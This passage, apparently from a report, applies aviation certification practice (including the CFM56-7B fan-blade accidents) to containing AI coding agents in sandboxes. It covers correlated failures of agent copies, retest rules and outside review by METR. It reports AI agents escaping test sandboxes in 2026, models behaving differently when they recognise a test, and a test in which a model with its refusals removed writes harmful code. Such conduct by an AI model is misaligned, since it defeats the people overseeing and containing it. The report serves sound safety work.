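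Across 325 tasks, using this measure to choose permissions cut the share from 100 percent to 15.9 percent and lowered task completion from 79.4 percent to 78.2 percent. Leaving out the step that accounts for the attacker's best starting point raised the share to 27.3 percent and hardly changed task completion. Counting permissions is therefore a poor substitute for tracing what an attacker could reach through them.

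The researchers compared the software's predictions with what agents could actually reach in 200 random cases. The software predicted 93.8 percent of what the agents could reach and wrongly included an average of 0.7 tools. It missed a chain in seven cases, all involving a credential passed on in ordinary language rather than as a labelled value. Models stronger than the 2024 ones in the study may be better at finding such chains.

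Underestimating how far a compromise can spread is worse than overestimating it. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of cloud security investigations, points out that an underestimate leads people to neglect the asset that matters most. With an overestimate, the shop spends an afternoon investigating a chain that doesn't work. So a reviewer should keep doubtful links on the list, and the sandbox test with hidden markers can then show whether an agent finds anything the list left out.

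### Copies that fail alike

The calculation for the two backups treated the three failures as independent. That is reasonable for pieces of metal, but operators often run several copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often pairs of agents failed together on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Ordinary code, not another model, checked whether each agent had broken a rule. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of a small Mistral model, one copy failed 39.4 percent of the time and the other 37.2 percent. Both failed on 36.3 percent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures had been independent. In 90 percent of the tasks where at least one copy failed, both did.

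The second agent in each pair worked from the first one's output, so it may have inherited some errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap was still 83 percent when the copies never saw each other's work. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the association, but it remained strong, and choosing a model from a different company made no reliable further difference.

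Stronger models fail less often, but their failures may not be independent. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about 2 expected if their failures were independent. In these failures the agents broke business rules rather than escaping a sandbox, so applying the result to containment is an inference.

Two other studies also found that failures coincide more often than predicted. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program, written by various combinations of agent, model and programming language. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2 percent), twice what a statistical model predicted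 from how often pairs of models failed together. Checking models two at a time can therefore miss weaknesses that all of them share.

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. In the shop, two unrelated models that read the same hostile delivery note might both act on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring their behaviour instead.

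The effect on the risk depends on how the operator arranges the copies. Suppose the shop gives each backup its own maintenance agent, and a confusing instruction gives each agent a 10 percent chance of deleting its backup. If the agents fail independently, the chance of losing both backups is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple correction, in which copies behave identically with probability ρ and independently the rest of the time. With *p* as each agent's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is

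ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*²

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.92 for the two Mistral copies. With ρ at a similar 0.9, the chance of losing both backups is 0.09 + 0.001 = 0.091, about nine times what the shop had assumed.

In the earlier example, similarity would lower the risk. If three copies with the same 60 routes all make exactly the same mistake, they hit the same backup three times and the other backup survives, so the figure of 0.054 falls towards zero. Similarity is dangerous when each copy has a different thing to protect, or when one copy checks another. A reviewer agent that runs on the same model as the coding agent will probably miss many of the same faults.

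An operator with no measurements of joint failures doesn't have to assume that agents fail independently. The chance that two agents both fail cannot exceed the smaller of their individual chances, so the shop should use 0.10 as the chance that both its backups fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a less pessimistic method for operators who have logs of agents working together. The method finds the worst pattern of joint failure that fits the logs. In a test with four copies of one model, all four succeeded on 53 percent of tasks. With data on single agents and pairs, the method gave a guaranteed minimum of 25 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41 percent.

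They also found that fitting a standard correlation model to such data can be misleading. In a simulation where the model was subtly wrong, its supposedly safe lower limit was correct in 36 percent of trials with 250 tasks but in only 1 percent with 2,000 tasks, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting it. The formula with ρ has the same weakness, so it is better for showing how large the error could be than for approving a design.

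### Other ways to put a number on the risk

Published methods for quantifying AI risk mostly measure either how often a system fails or how far a failure could spread. Levy and Perl's framework is the clearest example of the first. Once an authority has set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, a tester varies the inputs at random and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. Levy and Perl model the framework on aviation and deliberately leave out malicious attacks, which the hazard ratio also omits.

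Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency braking system and aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. Under the usual formula, showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion per trial would take about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 20, it would take 90. Levy and Perl's method needs fewer trials because it assumes that the system's scores follow a bell curve. In earlier tests on language models with simulated typing errors, the scores often didn't follow one, so the formal guarantee no longer applied, although the estimates stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the truth.

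Methods that measure how far a failure could spread are better suited to an agent that can search for more access. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent permissions, describes the usual measure as everything a program can access on a map of permissions. It also cites work that counts only what the agent seems to have authority over, based on the text it is currently reading. The wider measure is safer for containment because an agent can look for access beyond what that text shows.

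In *Bounded Agents*, whoever runs the system gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and gives each agent a damage budget. The software deducts from that budget before every action, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own access and budget. An attacker who takes over a helper agent far down the chain can therefore use only what that helper had left. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses permissions, without running the agents, to find combinations that are dangerous even though each agent's permissions look reasonable. Each result gives a person reason to investigate but does not prove that an attack would work.

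| Method | What it produces | What it assumes about failures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | Share of failures that end in catastrophe | They are random | An agent can choose its route |
| Levy and Perl | Upper limit on the failure rate | They are random, within a stated range of inputs | Leaves out attacks and unexpected inputs |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of high-risk tools within reach | An attacker picks the best starting point | Misses chains that run through ordinary language |
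| *Bounded Agents* | Damage budget for each agent | An attacker may control any agent | Depends on the scores people assign |
| *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* | Combinations of permissions to review | Agents may work together | Does not show that a combination is usable |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Guaranteed minimum success rate for a group | Agents may fail together in any pattern | Needs logs of the same agents at work |

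None of these gives a figure comparable to 1 in 20 for a directed failure, and the shop shouldn't try to convert one into such a figure, because if 15.9 percent of the high-risk tools remain within reach, one of them may be enough for a catastrophe.

Aviation regulators disagree about when to use probabilities. When EASA revised its guidance on debris from engines, the FAA objected to a probabilistic approach and recommended fixed limits on the size and energy of any piece of fan blade that leaves the engine. EASA rejected this because fixed limits don't account for how often such debris occurs. EASA's reasoning is fair for engines, which have decades of service records. An AI agent's operator has no comparable record, so a fixed limit is the better model for agents.

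## Keeping the approval valid after changes and accidents

A risk calculation describes a design at the time of approval. Afterwards, parts wear out, owners change them, and accidents reveal what the analysis got wrong. All of this has happened to the CFM56-7B, the engine on the Boeing 737-700 and 737-800. It passed its blade-off tests in 1996. Since 2016, three of these engines have lost a fan blade in flight, and each failure opened a hole in the fuselage. No piece of blade reached the fuselage by going straight through the casing in any of the three cases.

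### Two broken blades at Southwest Airlines

On 27 August 2016, Southwest Airlines flight 3472 was climbing through 31,000 feet when a fan blade in its left engine broke at the root. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the blade hit the fan casing and shattered, but no piece went through the casing. The pieces spiralled forward into the inlet, the ring at the front of the engine that guides air into the fan. Most of the inlet tore off, and a large part of it punched a 41 by 13 cm hole in the side of the aircraft. The cabin lost pressure, but the aircraft landed 21 minutes later with all 104 people on board unhurt.

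The blade broke because of a fatigue crack in its dovetail, the part of the root that slides into a slot in the disc. The dovetail had been under more stress than the engine's maker, CFM International, had predicted. The crack grew for about 15,000 flights under a protective coating, which hid it from the mechanics who had relubricated and visually inspected the blades 13 times since 2007. At the last check, in November 2015, the blade had lost so much coating that the maintenance manual allowed it only 50 more flights before an overhaul, but it made 1,396. Investigators found cracks in six more blades from the same engine. Nobody was required to count the blades' flights because the blades were not life-limited parts.

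Less than 20 months later, on 17 April 2018, a blade broke in the same way on Southwest flight 1380. The blade hit the bottom of the casing, where a fitting connects the casing to the fan cowl, a pair of panels that close around the casing. FlightGlobal reports that the fitting helped to flatten the underside of the engine, which Boeing needed for ground clearance. According to the NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, the fitting passed the force of the impact into the cowl, which cracked. The cracks spread and cut through the three latches holding its two halves together, and both halves largely broke away. Part of a latch struck the fuselage beside a window, and the window came out. One passenger died and eight had minor injuries.

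### What the certification tests left out

CFM had run eight rig tests and two full engine tests, and the results changed the design. In a rig test in August 1995, the tip of the blade went through the inlet about 26 degrees forward of the fan's plane of rotation, well outside the 15 degrees in the FAA's failure model. Boeing then had the inlet's manufacturer add a metal shield.

In the first engine test, in April 1996, the shield stopped the fragments and the inlet stayed on. But five neighbouring blades slid forward out of the disc, and the joint between the inlet's rear bulkhead and its attachment ring failed all the way round. Boeing and the inlet's manufacturer decided that the inlet needed neither a redesign nor another test. CFM fixed the part that held the blades in place and repeated the test that December, using a plain intake of similar weight and stiffness instead of the inlet.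 Engineers had also left the fan cowl off in the April test so that they could watch the casing, as is normal practice.

Boeing relied on analysis to show that the inlet and cowl would stay attached, and assumed that fragments would damage at most 100 degrees of the inlet's inner skin. On flight 3472 they damaged between 112.5 and 210 degrees, probably because the blade's root went forward along with its tip and middle. The cowl's design did not account for the force that the fitting at the bottom could transmit. In the tests, the blade had struck only at the top, which ch-aviation describes as the more likely position.

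The NTSB concluded that nobody could have predicted the events on flight 3472 from the test results and Boeing's analysis. That is probably fair for the exact sequence, but the joint that failed all the way round in the April 1996 test failed the same way on the flight. The people who saw this weakness in the test judged it acceptable because the inlet had stayed on.

### Repairs and a 2028 deadline

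After flight 3472, CFM developed an ultrasonic inspection that could find cracks under the coating, and introduced it in March 2017. Three days after flight 1380, CFM recommended regular ultrasonic inspections for every CFM56-7B fan blade. Regulators made them compulsory and tightened the requirements several times. By January 2020, ultrasonic and workshop inspections had found 19 more cracked blades, 16 of them after flight 1380.

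Inspections make a broken blade less likely but don't help once one has broken. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to make Boeing find the most dangerous places for a blade to hit the casing and redesign the fan cowl to survive such a hit. The new cowl was to go on both new and existing aircraft. The NTSB also asked the FAA and EASA to require engine and aircraft manufacturers to work together to analyse these impacts for every operating condition, and to use the findings when designing the engine's housing.

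The FAA issued three directives in 2025, covering the inlet, the fan cowl and the exhaust nozzle. The inlet directive requires stronger attachment at the rear bulkhead and new crushable spacers, which absorb energy where the inlet meets the casing. The fan cowl directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), applies to 1,979 US aircraft and puts the cost of the main modification at $13,300 per aircraft, or about $26 million in total. Aircraft without the modifications may not fly after 31 July 2028, more than ten years after the passenger's death.

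### The Ryanair accident of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, a 737-800 that Malta Air was operating for Ryanair lost a fan blade from its right engine while climbing out of Thessaloniki, Greece. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the crew saw a high-vibration warning at about 16,000 feet and reduced power. The vibration fell, and they continued to climb. The vibration then rose to the top of the recorder's scale within 19 seconds, and they heard a bang. Fragments knocked out a window at row 11 and pierced the lower fuselage. One passenger, who was partly lodged in the window opening until others pulled him back, was seriously injured. The other 154 people on board were unhurt.

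Investigators found two holes in the inlet ahead of the fan, each about 35 by 25 cm, but no sign that fragments had gone through the engine's casings. The joint at the inlet's rear bulkhead had again failed all the way round, but this time the inlet and fan cowl stayed attached.

The blade broke through its dovetail, and about 37 percent of the broken surface showed signs of fatigue. The crack began on the concave side near the trailing edge, whereas the crack on flight 3472 began on the convex side near the leading edge. The type of fatigue was different too. The Southwest blades had low-cycle fatigue, from the stress of repeated flights, while the marks on this blade were consistent with larger than usual loads that repeat more often than once a flight. Mechanics had inspected the blades with ultrasound in November 2025 and again on 24 May 2026, 253 flights before the accident, and found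 nothing.

Investigators found bird remains in three places in and around the engine, and crews had reported four suspected bird strikes on it in the previous 12 months. The NTSB sent the remains to a Smithsonian Institution laboratory. According to CBS News' *Evidence of bird strike found after passenger nearly sucked out* (2026), investigators did not know whether the remains came from the accident or from an earlier strike. Ryanair's chief executive had already blamed a foreign object, and The Air Current reports that the head of the NTSB rebuked him for it. The preliminary report gives no cause, and the NTSB's investigation page, *Ryanair Uncontained Engine Failure followed by Cabin Depressurization and Passenger Window Injury* (2026), still labelled its information preliminary on 13 August.

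The aircraft had none of the modifications in the three 2025 directives, but it was flying legally because the deadline was two years away. The modifications might not have protected the passenger. They are mainly meant to keep the inlet, cowl and nozzle from breaking away, and in this accident the inlet stayed on and the debris escaped through holes in it.

On 31 July the FAA proposed a new inspection directive with an improved ultrasonic procedure that covers a larger area of the blade. de Vries (2026), in *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades*, puts the cost at $340 for each of 4,553 US engines. He quotes the FAA as saying it had "received no factual information" linking the Ryanair failure to the defect the proposal addresses. Corry (2026), in *United States FAA mandates expanded CFM56 fan blade inspection programme*, reports that CFM was preparing the new instructions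 before the accident. The FAA did cite the accident as one reason for allowing 30 days for comments instead of 45. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) contains a parallel proposal. Both proposals keep the existing schedule for most engines, with a first inspection before 17,000 flights and another at least every 1,600.

### Approving the sandbox as installed

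By analogy, an AI agent's operator should approve the whole installation, retest it after changes and inspect it between tests.

A sandbox vendor can test its product well and still not know what a customer will attach to it. Suppose the online shop sends its sandbox's logs to a collector so that staff can see what the coding agent is doing. The collector also gathers logs from the shop's other servers and has administrator rights on them. If the agent can take control of the collector, it can reach all those servers too. The vendor's tests would not have included the collector, and the shop may not think of it as one of the agent's connections. Similarly, the fitting under the 737's engine was there for a different purpose and carried a load that nobody had calculated.

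The shop's own sandbox test had a related gap. It had to use simulated services while nobody knew whether the sandbox would contain the agent. But a simulated package store, like the plain intake in CFM's final test, may not fail the way the real one does. After the sandbox passes, the shop should run a shorter version of the test with its real package store, log collector and database software, holding dummy data and disconnected from live systems.

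The tests should also start from different places, just as a blade can hit different parts of the casing. The agent usually begins in its shell, but testers could also start it with control of the package store, the log collector or the database software in separate runs, and see what it can reach from each. They should include starting points that seem unlikely, because Boeing's analysis missed the impact point at the bottom of the engine.

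None of this works unless the vendor and the operator share information. The vendor should state the assumptions behind its test results, for instance that no two sandboxes share a folder or a package store. The operator should confirm each assumption or test the installation without it. The NTSB made essentially the same request of engine and aircraft manufacturers.

### Which changes need a retest

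A full retest repeats the entire sandbox test, including its 72-hour runs and ten passes. A partial retest should take a day or less, because it repeats the search for chains of routes but tests only what the change could affect. The division below is a proposal.

| Change | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same model | Full if a catastrophe could follow when the sandbox or a human reviewer fails; otherwise partial | It may find flaws that the old model missed |
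| New tool that runs code or opens a new connection | Full | It adds a way out of the sandbox |
| Any other new tool | Partial | It may complete a chain with existing access |
| Wider permissions for an existing credential | Partial | The same mistake can do more damage |
| Narrower permissions | None, but update the record | The agent can reach less |
| New permitted site | Partial | The site may pass data elsewhere |
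| More computing or time per job | Full if the new limit exceeds what the test covered with its safety margin | The agent can search for longer |
| Security fix for the sandbox or host | Partial, after installing the fix | Waiting would leave a known flaw open |
| Different sandbox product, or a major new version | Full | The old results describe different software |
| New connection on a service the agent uses | Partial | The agent may gain a route without any change to its own settings |
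| New instructions for the agent | Partial, using accidental mistakes | Containment should not depend on instructions, but the pattern of mistakes may change |
| Break-in through the same product elsewhere | Partial at once; full if the original test could not have revealed the flaw | The failure model may be incomplete |

Suppose the shop wants to give its coding agent a newer model and access to the developers' bug tracker, where the agent would read reports and post comments. The shop keeps the old configuration running under its existing approval and builds the new one separately.

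A reviewer searches for chains first, because that takes only an afternoon. The tracker adds three obvious routes: reading reports, posting comments and attaching files. The search also finds that a developer once set the tracker to publish the latest code whenever somebody writes "release" in a comment. The agent could post that word and put its own code on the live website without a developer's review. The website can read customers' names and addresses, so the chain could end in what the shop has defined as a catastrophe. The shop removes the automatic step. Because customers write some of the bug reports, the shop also has a model without tools reduce each report to an error code and a page name.

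The shop runs the full test next because the tracker is a new connection and the shop still relies on a developer to catch harmful code. The new model finds the planted weakness in two hours, compared with five for the old one. In the third run, the agents post 11,000 comments overnight and nobody else can use the test tracker. Nothing has escaped, but the shop counts this as a failure because its staff depend on the real tracker. It limits the agents to a combined 50 comments a day and starts the test again. Ten runs of 72 hours each take 30 days on one set of machines, or three days on ten sets.

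Last, the testers check the developer's review. With its refusals removed, each of the two models writes 20 harmful changes, which the testers mix with ordinary ones. The developer catches 18 of the old model's harmful changes and 13 of the new model's. With so few changes the difference could be chance, but a review that misses 7 out of 20 is weak protection. The sandbox test could not have shown this, because code is supposed to leave the sandbox. The shop postpones adopting the new model until it has moved the billing code into a separate service that cannot read names and addresses.

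### Inspecting between tests

Periodic inspection suits cracks that grow slowly. Ultrasound every 1,600 flights would have given mechanics about nine chances to find the growing crack in the blade that broke on flight 3472, although the crack might have been too small to detect at first. The Ryanair blade is less reassuring because it failed soon after a clean inspection. The NTSB has not established whether there was a crack to find on 24 May.

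Changes around an agent can give even less warning. A payment key copied into the sandbox is as dangerous after a minute as after a month. If such a mistake can happen at any time, a weekly inspection leaves the key there for three and a half days on average. The shop should instead compare the installation with its approved record before every job and refuse to start if they differ. If jobs run one after another and last at most four hours, the agent can reach a new key for at most four hours.

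The record should list the versions of the model, sandbox and host software, every tool and credential with its permissions, and every connection, including the connections of the services the agent uses. The check should also look up newly published flaws in those versions and stop the agent if a fix is overdue. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider may change it without changing its name. The shop can't inspect such a model directly, but it can give it the same tasks each day and look for changes in the results.

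Comparing settings is not enough. An engineer who reads a list of blocked sites learns what the filter is supposed to do but not whether it works, just as mechanics who looked at a coated dovetail saw the coating but not the metal under it. A program inside the sandbox should regularly try to contact a forbidden site, use an expired credential and read another job's files. If any attempt succeeds, the agent should stop.

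Old faults can also return. Sun Country Airlines pointed out to the FAA that an airline might replace a modified fan cowl with an unmodified one. The FAA answered that operators must keep the required configuration, and that each flight without it is a separate violation. Restoring a server from an old backup can likewise bring back a deleted key or an unpatched program, so the shop should run its checks after every restoration. The FAA also set a deadline at the end of 2029 for a redesigned cowl latch and bright paint inside an access door, to prevent the cowl or door from coming open in flight after a maintenance mistake. A shop could make its own mistakes easy to see too, for instance by marking every job that runs outside the approved configuration in red on the staff's screens.

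Staff should also suspend the approval after any unexplained boundary crossing until they have removed the access that made it possible, even if the alerts have stopped. On the Ryanair flight, the vibration reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.7 before takeoff, more than eight minutes before the bang, but fell when the crew reduced power. Restarting an agent can also make a symptom disappear, and OpenAI's rebuilt package service kept agents off the internet for only about a day.

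### Can testing keep up with weekly changes?

An engine design may stay in service for decades, while a company can change an agent's tools every week and its model several times a year, so an approval tied to one configuration may seem impractical. Cost is a bigger obstacle than time. A full retest of ten runs takes three days if they run in parallel, but at $10,000 a run, retesting every week would cost $5.2 million a year.

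The shop could keep one approved configuration and change it only four times a year, which would cut the cost to $400,000. But any faults in that configuration would remain between changes. The Ryanair aircraft met every rule in force while lacking modifications that the FAA had already judged necessary. Aviation accepts such delays partly because airlines need time to modify thousands of aircraft. Delays are harder to justify in software, and agents and attackers can start using a flaw the day it is published. The shop therefore has to apply security fixes immediately, even to a fixed configuration, and test them afterwards.

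Automated retesting is much cheaper. A program can repeat the search for chains and a set of short attacks after every change, and report the results the next morning. But it only repeats tests somebody has already thought of. If the CFM56-7B had been tested every week by releasing a blade at the top of the engine, it would have kept passing, and the tests would never have shown what happened when a blade was released at the bottom. A newer model may also have been trained on published tests. People still need to add new attacks, especially after an accident somewhere else.

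Aviation regulators differ on whether an approval can cover future versions. American Airlines asked the FAA to accept later FAA-approved revisions of Boeing's instructions without amending the directive. The FAA said it could not, because federal publishing rules do not allow a directive to refer to documents that do not yet exist, so an airline has to ask for permission to use a later revision. EASA's proposal for the fan blades accepts later revisions if they have been approved. An operator that sets its agent to use whatever model the provider currently labels "latest" is more permissive than either regulator, because nobody on the operator's side has approved the new version.

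The best compromise is probably to let the agent's access determine how much testing a new model needs. If the agent could take over every program it can contact and still not cause a catastrophe, a stronger model can't make the worst outcome much worse, unless the reviewer has missed a chain, so overnight automated tests are enough for most updates. If safety depends on the sandbox holding or on a developer noticing harmful code, each new model needs the full test, and the operator should adopt new models only a few times a year. This gives the shop a commercial reason to separate its billing code from customers' details, because it could then update the agent's model far more often at little cost.

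## Who would judge that an agent is contained

So far the online shop has approved its own coding agent. Its staff chose the failures to design for, ran the tests, and decided what counted as a catastrophe and which changes needed a retest. An engine manufacturer does most of this work too, but airlines cannot fly its engine until someone outside the company has accepted the results.

### How aviation divides the work

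The company seeking a certificate, called the applicant, proposes how to show that its design meets each rule, then carries out the tests and analysis at its own expense. FAA engineers review the evidence and watch some of the tests, but they do not repeat the work. They decide, rule by rule, whether the design complies.

The FAA has too few engineers to make every one of these decisions, so it delegates many of them to the applicant's own staff. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, an approved company can carry out certification tasks on the agency's behalf (FAA, 2026). An independent group within Boeing does this and represents the FAA.

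The NTSB investigates accidents but writes no aviation rules and issues no certificates, so it can criticise an approval without criticising its own work. However, it cannot make anyone follow its advice. In 2019 it asked for a stronger fan cowl on the 737, and the FAA issued its directive in 2025.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator that delegates most of the checking can lose the knowledge it needs to check the delegates. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls reacted to a false reading from one sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about this software to judge Boeing's certification proposals independently.

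An airworthiness certificate confirms that one newly built aircraft is safe to operate, whereas a type certificate approves the design. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The two groups produced comparable findings over eight months, so the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026. The FAA expects its inspectors to use the time they save to find problems earlier in production.

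Alternating weeks was a sensible way to run the trial, because both groups judged aircraft from the same factories, and a lenient group would probably have stood out. But Boeing's staff presumably knew about the comparison, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures. The trial also covered how Boeing builds its aircraft, while the fault in the MAX was in the design.

An AI developer could earn delegated powers in a similar way. Its safety team and an outside reviewer would judge the same proposed changes separately. Once their decisions had matched for long enough, the safety team could approve routine changes alone. The outside reviewer would still decide on new designs and on any change that could lead to a catastrophe.

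### What the law requires

Several AI laws and voluntary commitments now cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Details of the American measures below come from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

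| Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State law since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | State law from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
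| Illinois SB 315 | State law from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, which the European Commission has been able to enforce on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Transparency and risk reduction; fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales |

None of these measures requires a developer to put a failed agent in its sandbox and see whether it gets out. The White House accord may later include such a test, because minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors a month earlier, so the auditors may have to start work without a common standard.

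The California and New York laws leave much of a safety framework's content to the developer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company has supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility. The complaint matters for containment because the escapes of summer 2026 happened during tests, not in products on sale.

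The reporting deadlines in both state laws start when the developer discovers an incident, so a 72-hour limit would not have sped up the report of a break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months. California also limits reportable incidents mostly to those involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report an agent that stole a few hundred rows of a company's data.

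The state laws also don't cover the online shop, because it did not train its model. This is like regulating the company that makes a jet engine but not the company that builds the aircraft.

The European Commission has the broadest powers. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

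Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply at the stage when developers switch off a model's safeguards, which is when containment matters most.

### Who investigates an escape

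AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the incidents of summer 2026, the companies and AISI investigated their own tests, with some outside help. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its own report on the Hugging Face intrusion. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a separate report by AISI on its website. AISI had run the tests and had deliberately given the agents internet access, which it no longer does as standard. Its report was therefore independent of Anthropic, but it came from the organization whose decisions had made the incident possible.

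Companies have an interest in how others understand the cause of a failure. One of Calvin's complaints is about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called its models' break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. An investigator with no stake in the answer might have reached the same view at first, but people would have had more reason to trust it.

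Outside review can help even before it begins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was gathering material to share with METR when it found the transcripts its first search had missed, including the January break-in.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the closest thing in AI to an outside finding of compliance. The most relevant one concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

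Most of that argument is about the models themselves, and is like the case under the engine rules that a disc will not burst. Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment which it has not detected is very unlikely. One of the eight numbered claims is closer to a case for an engine casing, because it is about what would happen if a model did have such misalignment. Anthropic claims only that the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In the public version, the description of sandboxing during training and testing takes up about a page of an appendix.

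Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

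Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

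This is an honest finding, but nobody could use it as a containment certificate, because it depends on the models' limits and so gets weaker with each more capable model. A finding about a barrier would at least give the company something to test again.

METR (2026) had raised a different doubt in an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and other materials, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. This is less of a problem when the pass criteria depend on what the agent reached rather than on how it behaved, though an agent that recognises a test could still hold back.

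METR has since gained much more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

An AI developer can still redact the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk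 Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In October, readers could see everything METR wanted to publish about the one document it had read. In November, METR had deeper access and had seen far more, but readers had to take most of it on trust. Aviation also keeps much of a manufacturer's test data confidential. People accept this partly because the FAA can demand data and refuse a certificate.

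METR has no such power, and this is the main objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote a month before the new terms began, and Anthropic's lack of a veto under those terms answers part of the criticism. METR can publish a warning, but it still can't stop Anthropic from using the model.

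### Should AI copy aviation certification?

Levy and Perl think an authority should certify AI systems against a numerical limit on failures. They point out that European, American and Chinese rules all assume somebody can assess a system's risk before release, yet none defines acceptable risk as a number or explains how to measure it. They cite research finding that providers under the EU Act largely certify themselves. A published limit would give a certificate a definite meaning, because another tester could repeat the test against the same limit and confirm or overturn the result.

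There is also evidence against relying on ordinary benchmarks. In one study, minor changes in how testers formatted a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time, so whether a model passes could depend on the format the testers chose.

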